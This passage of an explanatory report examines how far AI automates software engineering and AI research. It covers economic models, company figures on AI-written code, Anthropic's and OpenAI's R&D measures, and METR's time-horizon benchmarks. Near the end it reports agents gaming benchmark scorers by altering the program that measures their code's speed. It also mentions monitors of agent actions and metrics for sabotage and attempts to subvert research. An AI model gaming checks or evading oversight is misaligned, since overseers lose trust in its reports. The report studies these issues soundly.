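The model also doesn't show what happens as technology improves. The firm makes one decision at given prices, so if it automates only part of the job today, that doesn't establish that it will still do so in ten years. The paper assumes that the price of computing falls by a factor of about 1.2 a year. If all the costs of data and training fell at that rate, a 37-fold increase would take about 18 years to offset. Better training methods would shorten this, but hand-labeled data might not get cheaper at all.

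### Runs of steps without a human check

Even a fairly unreliable AI system can take over a lot of work if nobody has to check each step separately. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a job as an ordered series of steps that must all be completed. A person can do a step by hand, or give it to AI and check the result. The firm can also let AI do several adjacent steps, called a chain, with a person checking only the last one.

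An AI attempt at a step succeeds with probability *q*. If it fails, the person tries again, so a step that takes *t* minutes to request and check takes *t*/*q* minutes on average. A chain works only if every step in it succeeds, which gives:

**expected time = t for the last step / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)**

Suppose an engineer has to make four connected changes, to a database, the server code, the payment page and the automated tests. Each takes 30 minutes by hand. To check AI's work, the engineer has to build the whole system and try it out, which takes 60 minutes whether AI made one change or all four. If the engineer considers each change separately, they should make each one by hand, because checking AI's version would take twice as long.

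| AI's success rate on each step | Four steps by hand | Four steps as a chain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 120 minutes | 960 minutes |
| 84% | 120 minutes | 121 minutes |
| 85% | 120 minutes | 115 minutes |
| 95% | 120 minutes | 74 minutes |
| 99% | 120 minutes | 62 minutes |

The firm still uses no AI after the improvement from 50% to 84%. At 85% it gives AI all four steps, since no shorter chain is worth using at that point. But this saves the engineer only five minutes, or 4% of the human work time. Most of the time saving comes later, as the chain becomes more reliable.

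A chain can also include a step that AI does badly. In an example from the paper, AI succeeds at the middle of three steps only 30% of the time, and a person could do that step in about half the time AI needs. The step before it is slow for a person, but AI nearly always gets it right. Giving each step to whoever does it better takes 35.4 units of time, while a chain of all three takes 15.6. The firm accepts repeated failures at the middle step because a chain is the only way to avoid spending so much time on the first.

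The order of the work matters for the same reason. Demirer and colleagues describe a job with two steps that suit AI and two that don't. The firm uses AI for both suitable steps if they are next to each other, but does everything by hand if the two kinds alternate. Estimating how many of an engineer's tasks AI can do would therefore not be enough to predict how many it will do.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that checking a long run is no harder than checking its last step. If each extra step in the engineer's chain added 15 minutes of checking, AI would need a success rate of about 97% per step, instead of 85%, before the firm used it. The model also assumes that the person always notices a failure and that the next attempt has the same chance of success as the last. But some mistakes only become visible months later, and a coding agent that has misunderstood a fault may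 well misunderstand it again.

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions, using ratings of what AI can do, Anthropic's data on what people use it for, and the order of steps in a job. They took the order for business processes from a framework documented by practitioners, and used a language model to generate it for the occupations in O*NET. In both datasets, the steps that AI performs are next to each other more often than they would be by chance. Of two similar steps, AI is more likely to do the one whose neighbours it also does. Among workflows with the same share of steps suited to AI, it does less where those steps are scattered.

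This fits the model, but none of these measures records where people check the work. Neighbouring steps may also go to AI together because they use the same files or software, or because one person does both and likes using AI. Comparing similar steps in different workflows addresses some of these other explanations, though probably not all.

Demirer and colleagues assume that every chain ends with a person, so in their model human work shrinks to one final check as AI approaches perfect reliability, but never to zero. In the example, the engineer would still spend 60 minutes, so the speed-up could never exceed 2. Because the final check is an assumption, the model can't show that firms will always need one.

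Over a longer period, firms in the model can also change which tasks belong to each job. As in Gans's model of job boundaries, they weigh the cost of paying an expert's rate for simple work against the cost of handing it to someone else. AI removes skilled steps from a job, which makes it cheaper to keep a broad job whole, but it may also make hand-offs cheaper, which favors splitting the job.

### Data from the work itself

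In the two models above, AI's ability comes from outside the job or from a firm's decision to pay for it. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) makes it depend on the work itself. Workers doing a task produce data that make machines better at it, and the machines eventually replace them. The model describes an entire economy, but the reasoning also applies to the tasks within a job.

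Whether this process ends in full automation depends on two numbers. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, describes how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. A value below 1 means that tasks are complements. The other number, *η*, describes how strongly machines benefit from more data. If data on one task are no use for any other, the condition for full automation in the limit is:

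**σ ≤ 1/η**

A simple case shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose a machine's productivity at a task equals the amount of data for that task raised to the power *η*, and task A has ten times as much data as task B. If machines do both, the economy produces 10^(*ση*) times as much of A. When *σ* and *η* are both 0.5, it produces only 1.8 times as much. Task B then gains less data than A but much more in proportion to what it has, so it catches up. Raising *σ* to 3 makes the economy produce 32 times as much of A, and A's lead keeps growing. Production concentrates on the tasks that already have plenty of data, and automation can stay partial permanently.

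Tasks in software are probably complements. An online shop can't make up for a broken payment system by adding product pages, so somebody has to keep fixing payments, and each repair produces some data. If *σ* is below 1, as it is when tasks are complements, the condition holds for any *η* up to 1.

Spillovers, where data from one task make machines better at another, can also lead to full automation. Farboodi and colleagues show that if a chain of such links connects every task to every other, the economy approaches full automation whatever the values of *σ* and *η*. For example, data from ordinary debugging might help machines fix unusual faults, even if there are few records of those faults.

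But "in the limit" can mean a very long time. If the amount of capital is fixed, the share of tasks that people do eventually falls as a power law. Suppose this share fell in inverse proportion to time and reached 10% after five years. It would reach 1% only after 50 years. If it fell exponentially instead, it would reach 1% after ten years. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but people keep them because human labor is cheaper.

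Automation can also progress very unevenly. Machines may improve quickly at a core of closely related tasks, because data from one helps with the others, while little of what they learn helps with tasks outside the core. Someone who looked only at the core tasks would expect the rest to be automated far sooner than they are.

Farboodi and colleagues assume that data never lose their value and that more data always make machines better, but neither is quite true of software. Records of how engineers repaired a system become less useful when the company replaces it, and some faults happen too rarely to produce much data before the replacement. The model also has a fixed set of tasks, so its engineers can't move on to new work that machines have no data about. The paper doesn't give dates for any of the changes it describes.

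Wages grow without limit if automation stays partial because tasks are easy to substitute, but they rise at first and then stagnate if automation becomes complete. Complementary tasks protect workers as long as machines don't improve, but they also direct more production, and therefore more data, to the tasks that people still do.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, also assume that tasks are complements, but they use the assumption to measure how much automation has contributed to growth. Their main measure is total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more labour and capital can't explain.

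By one calculation, the US private business sector would have had essentially no growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 if no further tasks had passed from people to machines after 1950. The calculation assumes that people and the machines already in use would still have improved at their historical rates.

This may seem surprising, since the machines of 1950 would have become vastly better. But output in the model stays tied to the slowest tasks. If all tasks are equally important, it equals:

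**output = (average of y^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))**

where *y* is the amount of each task. Suppose there are ten tasks, *σ* is 0.5, and the economy starts with one unit of each. If machines increase nine of them tenfold, total output rises to 5.3. If they increase those nine a hundredfold, it rises to 9.2, and it can never exceed 10 while the tenth task stays at one unit. With *σ* at 0.5 the formula is the same as Amdahl's law. If tasks were substitutes instead, with *σ* at 2, the hundredfold increase would raise output to 83, and the tenth task would hardly matter.

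The workers who used to do the other nine tasks can move to the tenth, which raises the limit. But once they have all moved, further growth depends on how fast people get better at the tenth task. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the productivity of machines has grown at least 5 percentage points a year faster than that of people, even after crediting people with all other sources of productivity growth. The gain from automating a task comes after the switch, as the task improves at the machine's pace. There is no immediate gain because a firm switches just when the machine and the worker cost the same.

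Jones and Tonetti's model leaves open whether machines take over the last tasks, and they simulate three possibilities. If machines eventually do everything, growth becomes explosive. If people always keep a small set of tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve, and nearly all income goes to labour. In the third case, the shares of income going to labour and capital stay constant. Output per person is very similar in all three for the next 75 years. In the main simulation, faster automation raises output by only 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060, compared with steady growth.

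Economic growth would therefore be a very poor guide to whether partial automation is permanent, because most of today's engineers would have retired by the time the paths diverged. Jones and Tonetti call their results very preliminary, mainly because they used ChatGPT to estimate what share of tasks machines had taken over at each date. They also assume that *σ* is below 1, which makes the slow tasks so important.

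### Which assumptions software firms can check

Three assumptions account for most of the disagreement, and each affects how long people keep part of the work.

| Assumption | If it holds | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gets cheaper over time | Firms that stopped short of full automation have a reason to go further | People keep the cases where AI makes too many errors |
| Hand-offs between people and AI are expensive | AI takes over long runs of steps, often several at once | People and AI divide the work step by step |
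| Data on rare tasks accumulate | Machines eventually catch up on those tasks | The rare tasks stay with people and limit output |

Hand-offs are the easiest of these to observe in software. Review systems record when a change was ready, who looked at it and when they approved it, and coding agents' logs record how many steps ran before a person intervened. If the chaining model is right, a better AI model should suddenly lengthen these unsupervised runs in some workflows and leave them unchanged in others. A steady increase everywhere would count against it. The records are a less reliable measure of how long an engineer spends working out what the agent did, since someone may think about a change all morning and then approve it within a minute of opening it.

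Firms could measure the cost of accuracy, though few are likely to have done it properly. They would need to keep a fixed set of real tasks and record what it costs to get 90% and then 99% of them right with each new AI model. That cost has to include the time people spend checking, which a benchmark score leaves out. The set would have to be large, because at a 1% error rate even 1,000 tasks produce only about ten failures. Firms should base the accuracy they require on how often their own engineers' changes cause faults.

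Data on rare tasks are the hardest for outsiders to observe. Companies write reports on serious failures but seldom publish them in full, and outsiders usually can't tell what an AI laboratory has trained on. Farboodi and colleagues cite press reports that AI companies are building simulated workplaces and want to train on recordings of professionals at work. Those efforts could supply data on tasks that leave little trace in public code. But firms have little reason to collect enough such data, since much of the benefit goes to others.

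An indirect test is to compare AI's success on common and rare faults over several generations of models. If the gap narrows, either the data or the spillovers are helping with rare faults. If AI keeps improving on common faults but not on rare ones, engineers could keep handling the rare ones for a long time, even at a company where AI writes all the code.

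## Company figures for the share of work that AI does

The records that would show how quickly people's part of the work is shrinking are mostly inside companies. The figure companies usually publish is the share of their code that AI writes. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also began to publish estimates of the share of their research and development (R&D) that AI does. All of these figures come from firms that sell AI. The newer ones cover AI laboratories, where the work may differ a lot from software engineering elsewhere.

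### Shares of code

In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at 50% by early 2026, citing Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google has since put it at 75%.

The share of new code written by AI doesn't distinguish between a line that AI finished after an engineer typed the first half and a whole change that an agent wrote from a one-sentence request. Finishing the line saves a few seconds, while the agent's change may save an afternoon. Google's share could have tripled because of better completion, because of agents, or because of both.

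Anthropic's share rose faster. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before February 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. Merged code is code that has been added to the shared codebase, so the figure leaves out scripts that someone runs once and throws away. The Decoder reports that the share is over 90% when scripts and experimental code are included. Amodei may have been using this wider count when he said in February 2026 that Anthropic had already reached 90%, which would explain why his figure was higher than the "more than 80%" that the company claimed for merged code three months later.

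Some engineers reportedly leave all or almost all of their coding to AI. The Decoder mentions an Anthropic employee who had written no code for about five months, and Chan and colleagues quote Amodei as saying that some of the strongest engineers he has met hand over almost all their coding. These reports are probably accurate, since people know whether they have typed any code. But these engineers may not be typical, and they still do work other than coding.

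| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 25% rising to 75% | New code | How much of each change an engineer had already worked out |
| Anthropic, over 80% | Merged code | One-off scripts and experimental code |
| Anthropic, over 90% | Merged code, scripts and experimental code | Time spent on instructions and review |
| Individual engineers, 100% | One person's code | Colleagues' code, and all work other than coding |

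Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity. Line counts can also miss work that AI does. Anthropic classified sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, by what the user was trying to accomplish. About 56% were for writing, fixing or testing code, 17% for operating software, 14% for planning or exploring, and 13% for producing analysis or prose. Many of those sessions would add nothing to a line count. The percentages don't measure how much of each activity AI has taken over, because a session counts as planning even if the user asks one question about a design and then works on it alone for three days.

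Figures for programmers in general are much lower than Anthropic's. The Next Web reports that Claude Code accounts for 4.5% of all public commits (recorded changes to a codebase) on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. That is about 2.6 million commits a week. The 4.5% leaves out private code and other companies' agents, so AI's total share is higher.

### Redwood's check of the 90% claim

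In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later, he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, and Amodei replied that it was true on many teams, but not uniformly.

*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, disputes the 90% claim, drawing on public statements by Amodei and private discussions with Anthropic employees. Redwood concluded that AI wrote around 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams and about 50% across the company. The share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if all useful code is counted, including scripts that ran only once. These estimates are based on what people said, so they could be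 off by quite a bit.

Redwood thought a reasonable version of the prediction would come true 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it. In May 2026, the fourteenth month, Anthropic's figure for merged code was over 80%. Amodei was therefore too optimistic about the date by months rather than years.

Even if AI did write 90% of the code, Redwood guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive, mainly because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. Suppose an engineer used to write 1,000 lines a week. Those lines are still needed, and AI now writes half of them. It also writes 4,000 lines that nobody would have bothered to write before, such as web pages for browsing experiment results. AI's share is then 4,500 out of 5,000 lines, or 90%. If each extra line is worth a tenth as much as an ordinary one, the week's code is worth only 1.4 times as much as before. Employees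 at an AI company may also raise the share by using AI where it doesn't help much, to learn how to use it or to test their own product.

One reader expected at least a fourfold gain. Engineers are responsible for the code they merge, the reader argued, so a gain this small would mean that the quality of Anthropic's code had fallen a lot. But well-written code can still be worth little, like the web pages in the example. The argument is stronger for a team that merges only code it would have written anyway. In February 2026, Amodei estimated a speed-up of 15% to 20% for AI development as a whole, which is much closer to Redwood's guess than to the reader's.

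Redwood Research still considers the share of merged code worth tracking, because it is easier to measure than the total speed-up. It would count the kind of code that employees write or might have written, and exclude code that models produce during their own training. It also wants Anthropic to publish the figure and explain how it was measured, for example in a system card, the document that a laboratory releases with a new model.

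### Rating tasks instead of counting lines

Rating tasks instead avoids giving a wordy program more weight than a short one. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, proposes a list of tasks and a scale for rating them. Epoch found O\*NET, the US government's occupational database, too broad. Its nearest occupation to AI researcher is "computer and information research scientist", and the first task listed there, analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, could describe almost anything an engineer does.

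Epoch's researchers listed more than sixty tasks at AI companies, based on earlier literature and brainstorming, and grouped them into six categories that follow the research cycle. The category for running things includes watching a training run and fixing problems that come up, keeping large computer clusters healthy, and keeping a model available to its users. The researchers split a task in two if AI could plausibly take over its parts at very different times.

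They then rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 to 5:

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing useful | All of the work |
| 1, marginal | Helps occasionally with lookups, ideas or polishing text | The work, in the same way as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Most of the driving, and all of the review |
| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and put the pieces together |
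| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5, autonomous | Does the task from end to end | Little or nothing |

Level 5 on every task would still fall slightly short of full automation, because the definition allows a little human involvement.

Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective and invites people to point out missing tasks. The list could also go out of date. A human researcher writes a memo to summarise the main results, but AI systems might pass results to each other in other ways. The memo task would then disappear without AI ever having learned to do it well. Epoch also accepts that AI might eventually do research in ways that don't resemble the human process at all, in which case a list of human tasks would miss most of what was happening.

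### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic used Epoch's scale to rate its own AI research and development. It sampled tasks from internal work records, including Slack messages, sorted them into groups and had Claude rate them. By August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, including the 26% that Claude led, so Claude collaborated without leading on roughly 64%. None of the work had reached level 5.

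The zero at level 5 depends partly on a strict definition. Epoch's version requires AI to do a task from end to end. In Anthropic's version, as Mint describes it, AI would also have to identify the problem, work out what needed doing, and deploy its solution. An agent that did a task perfectly after a person had chosen it might reach level 5 under Epoch's definition but not Anthropic's.

#### Why the share can jump

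A small, uniform improvement in AI could produce a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. Suppose a company has 100 tasks of equal size. Each has an exact position on the scale, such as 3.8, which the raters round down to a whole level. AI then improves by the same amount on every task.

| Number of tasks | Position at the start | After a rise of 0.2 | After a rise of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
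| 25 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| 39 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 26 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| **Share at level 4 or above** | **0%** | **26%** | **65%** |
| **Share at level 3 or above** | **90%** | **90%** | **100%** |

The first improvement is only a fifth of a level, but it raises the share at level 4 from zero to 26%, because about a quarter of the tasks were just below the threshold. Conversely, if a task went from 4.0 to 4.9, most of the supervision might disappear, but neither share would change.

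Anthropic's increase could still reflect a large change in how people work. An engineer whose task moves from level 3 to level 4 stops putting pieces together and starts approving results. But the speed of the increase depends on how many tasks are near the threshold, which makes the series risky to extrapolate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. Full automation would require level 5, and the share of work at that level has been zero so far, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

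#### Claude as the rater

Claude had helped to do much of the work it rated. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work, and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Claude might give an agent credit for a task that a person had to rescue. The records could add to this bias, because an agent can log every step it takes, while an engineer who spends an hour thinking about a strange result may leave no trace in Slack. The trend would still be informative if the bias stayed the same, but that would require the same model to rate every month's work and people to keep writing things down as they did before.

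Employee surveys aren't an easy alternative. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report. It found that the results were weak evidence about the overall level of risk because of problems with the sample size, the framing and the level of detail in the questions. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to give calibrated answers to surveys of this kind. The same difficulty applies to engineers' estimates of their own speed-up.

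An outsider with access to the company's data can provide a better check. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's R&D and published its results in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers were still in control and that much of the acceleration came from using AI as an assistant. This fits an index with most of the work at level 3 and none at level 5.

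METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It thought AI probably accounted for most of the increase. By this estimate, the speedup was far less than tenfold at a company where AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the work, although the rate at which models improve isn't the same as output per engineer.

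#### Hours and missing tasks

The 26% of tasks that Claude leads could also be a very different share of the hours. Suppose there are 100 tasks, and the 26 that Claude leads would each take a person one hour, while the other 74 would each take four hours. Claude then leads only 8% of the hours. If the lengths are reversed, it leads 58%.

If a task list leaves out work that is mostly done by people, AI's share looks larger than it is. Business Today reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. People have to decide what the agents should work on and whether to trust what they produce, and a list based on how researchers worked before agents might leave out this work. If the rated tasks covered only 80% of the hours and people did all the rest, a 26% share of the rated work would be about 21% of the total.

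### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI said in *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, that by its own measurements it had reached the milestone of an "automated research intern". This is a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities.

OpenAI's definition of "intern" includes human direction, but the term could still suggest more independence than the company's data support. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

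The figure also covers only the tasks that succeeded. Suppose agents attempted 100 tasks and succeeded at 60, with people intervening in 33 of those. The agents would then have completed 45% of the successful tasks without help, but only 27% of all the tasks they attempted. The amount of help also matters, because an intervention might be a one-line answer or an afternoon of repairs.

OpenAI's figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 26%. At level 4 a person still supervises and corrects, so a task could count as led by Claude even if someone had to intervene. A company could therefore report a high share at level 4 even if its engineers were interrupted all day.

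### Metrics that would fill the gaps

Six months before Anthropic published its index, Chan and colleagues had proposed 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI R&D. They recommend using several together, because none of them tracks automation reliably by itself. Five would help most with the gaps in the company figures:

| What is missing | Proposed metric | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| How people's hours change | Software that records how researchers divide their time | Privacy |
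| Whether AI's work is sound | Share of AI's outputs with defects, at each level of human oversight | Tracking each output and its later faults |
| What AI may do alone | A list of actions AI may take with and without human approval | Collecting permissions from every team and keeping them current |
| Who makes the big decisions | A survey on AI's role in each major decision, such as whether to start a training run | Agreeing on which decisions count |
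| Whether people still add anything | Trials comparing people, AI, and people working with AI | Recruiting enough skilled people |

Gans also recommends keeping time records. These could show, for example, that researchers had cut their coding from 15 hours a week to 3 but now spent 10 hours checking agents' work, a net saving of only 2 hours.

Defect rates would help predict whether people could do less of that checking. If code that people barely looked at had no more defects than code they reviewed closely, a company could safely review less. Engineers usually look hardest at the riskiest changes, so for a fair comparison the company would need to assign the level of review at random or compare very similar changes. Of the metrics Chan and colleagues recommend for tracking oversight, they expect this one to take companies the most effort.

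Several other metrics are easier to collect but harder to interpret. One is the number of researchers a company employs, which could fall because of automation or a shortage of money. Another is the share of R&D spending that goes on computing, which would rise if AI replaced staff but also if the company trained a larger model. A third is how a company divides its computing power between activities. Automation should shift more of it towards running models internally.

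The remaining six are staff surveys, tests of AI on research tasks, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance, tests for misaligned behaviour, trials of whether oversight would catch sabotage, and counts of real attempts by AI to subvert the research. The last three are mainly about how much oversight AI needs and whether the company can provide it.

Anthropic's September report included some data of this kind. According to Mint, an automated monitor checked every action Anthropic's agents took and blocked about one decision in 47,000, while a separate system escalated about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. This monitoring is meant to catch dangerous behaviour, so it doesn't measure how long engineers spend checking whether ordinary work is good.

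Companies may also be unwilling to publish the most useful numbers. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing sensitive metrics only with auditors or government officials, and METR's investigation was similar. METR had access to data on headcount, training compute, spending on agents and teams' code output, as quoted by thezvi. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check much of the evidence for them.

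## Benchmarks of task length and reliability

Outsiders who can't see a company's records can still test its models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, and most benchmarks report the share of tasks a model gets right. METR, the non-profit that investigated Anthropic's R&D, instead reports how long a task can be before a model starts to fail at it. An engineer can leave an agent alone with a task only if the agent usually gets it right, so METR's measure should help show how much checking people still have to do.

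### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon describes how hard the task is, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

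METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which has four steps:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is four hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates by experts or times from its own quality checks.
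2. The model attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 100% to 0%, to predict the model's success rate from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. METR reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve can be written as:

**success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)**

Here *t* is the task length, *H* is the 50% horizon, and *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the success rate is one half.

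The estimates have grown very quickly. The first four in the table are from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, April 2026). METR added the last in May.

| Model | Released or added | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

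Mythos Preview failed about half of the tasks that take a person two working days. The task length at which it succeeded 80% of the time was 3 hours 6 minutes, measured by how long the task takes a person.

### What the values imply for unsupervised work

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of these success rates in 2025. He assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need. This is called a constant hazard, and it means that success halves each time the task gets longer by one 50% horizon:

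**success rate = 2^(−t/H)**

An agent with a 16-hour horizon has a 4% chance of failing in each hour's worth of work, so it gets through 16 hours in a row only half the time. The table compares this model with a logistic curve drawn through METR's two values for Mythos Preview, taking the 50% horizon as exactly 16 hours.

| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Curve through METR's two values |
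|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 1 hour 11 minutes |
| 95% | 1 hour 11 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 4 minutes |

Everything below the 80% row is an extrapolation. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. If three of 228 tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would score below 99%.

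The measured 80% horizon is well below the 5.2 hours that a constant hazard predicts. Mythos Preview failed more of the shorter tasks than its results on the long ones would suggest. One explanation is that tasks differ in kind as well as length, so a short task can require something the model can't do at all. Another is that agents make many of their mistakes early, for example by misunderstanding the request, and are fairly unlikely to fail after that.

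The gap could also be noise. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for the 50% horizon. If the 50% horizon were 8.5 hours, a constant hazard would imply an 80% horizon of 2.7 hours, slightly below the measured value.

METR's results for GPT-5 are better evidence that tasks differ in kind. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it passes the mixed tasks half the time, its success rate on a first attempt is 50%. If failures were random, five attempts at each task would produce at least one success 97% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, they would do so only 66% of the time, because more attempts don't help with the tasks it always fails.

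If an AI's failures are random, someone has to check every result. If they are concentrated in certain kinds of task, engineers can learn which kinds to hand over without supervision, including some long ones, and which to keep. A 50% horizon doesn't identify those kinds, so a firm would have to work them out from its own records.

The time needed for checking also limits how much time a higher success rate can save. Suppose a team has 100 tasks that would each take an engineer three hours, and checking the AI's work on each takes 30 minutes. With an 80% success rate, the team spends 50 hours checking and 60 hours redoing the 20 failures by hand, for a total of 110 hours instead of 300. At 99%, it still spends 50 hours checking, plus 3 hours redoing the one failure.

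Most of the remaining time saving would come from skipping the checks. A check takes half an hour, and at an 80% success rate one task in five fails, so skipping checks saves time only if an uncaught failure adds less than 2.5 hours of work compared with one caught at once. At 99% the limit is 50 hours. Fixing a faulty page layout later might well add less than that, while a leak of customers' payment details would add far more.

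On the curve through METR's values, however, 99% reliability for Mythos Preview corresponds to tasks that would take a person about four minutes. An engineer could spend that long just writing the request. For longer work of the kind METR tests, the engineer would still have needed to check the result, unless the model had already proved reliable at that particular sort of task.

### Why the longest horizons are uncertain

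To find where a model's success drops off, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. It has few tasks left that the best models can't do. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Mythos Preview's result of "at least 16 hours" therefore means that it had reached the top of the range METR could measure.

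Small changes in the set of tasks had large effects on the estimates even before Mythos Preview. For Claude Opus 4.6, Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told him that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR also corrected a modelling mistake in March 2026.

One remedy is to add longer tasks. In January METR (2026) increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but the following month METR (2026) described even the larger set as "nearly saturated". Lee points out that METR pays its testers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Few experienced programmers could take a month off work to do it, and one person's time would be little guide to how long others would need.

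An agent may also cheat by satisfying the scoring program without doing the work, e.g. by changing the program that measures its code's speed. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for such runs, but it then has to decide how to count them. In June 2026, its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same set of tasks were 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated cheating.

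A run in which the agent cheated should count as a failure when measuring what work an employer can hand over to AI, because the employer doesn't get what it asked for. A study of what the model is capable of might reasonably exclude the run, since the agent might have been able to do the task honestly.

The human times are uncertain too. METR's testers have never seen the code before, whereas engineers usually work on systems they know. METR therefore thinks its times are probably too long for a professional doing equivalent work in their normal job, and compares its testers with new hires or freelancers. A task listed at 16 hours might take an engineer who knows the code much less time.

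METR has since updated this work. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that are more open-ended and others that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

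Those two tasks are closer to what senior researchers do than to most software engineering. Still, an engineer who decides how to test a new payment system also has to judge what is worth measuring, and no program can score that decision.

### Code that passes the tests

METR's original tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can score the results. Most engineering work isn't like that. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

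SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known coding benchmark, uses real work but is also scored automatically. It consists of 500 bugs and feature requests from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. A model receives the code and a description of the problem, and succeeds if its change passes tests the model hasn't seen.

OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark in February 2026 and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. It examined 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

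Flawed tests make models look worse than they are, and familiarity with the answers makes them look better. A model that has memorized the original fix may also pass a test that would reject a different but correct solution. On a benchmark with both faults, a rise from 80% to 90% may reflect better engineering or just more memorization. SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that OpenAI has also audited, relies on hidden tests in the same way.

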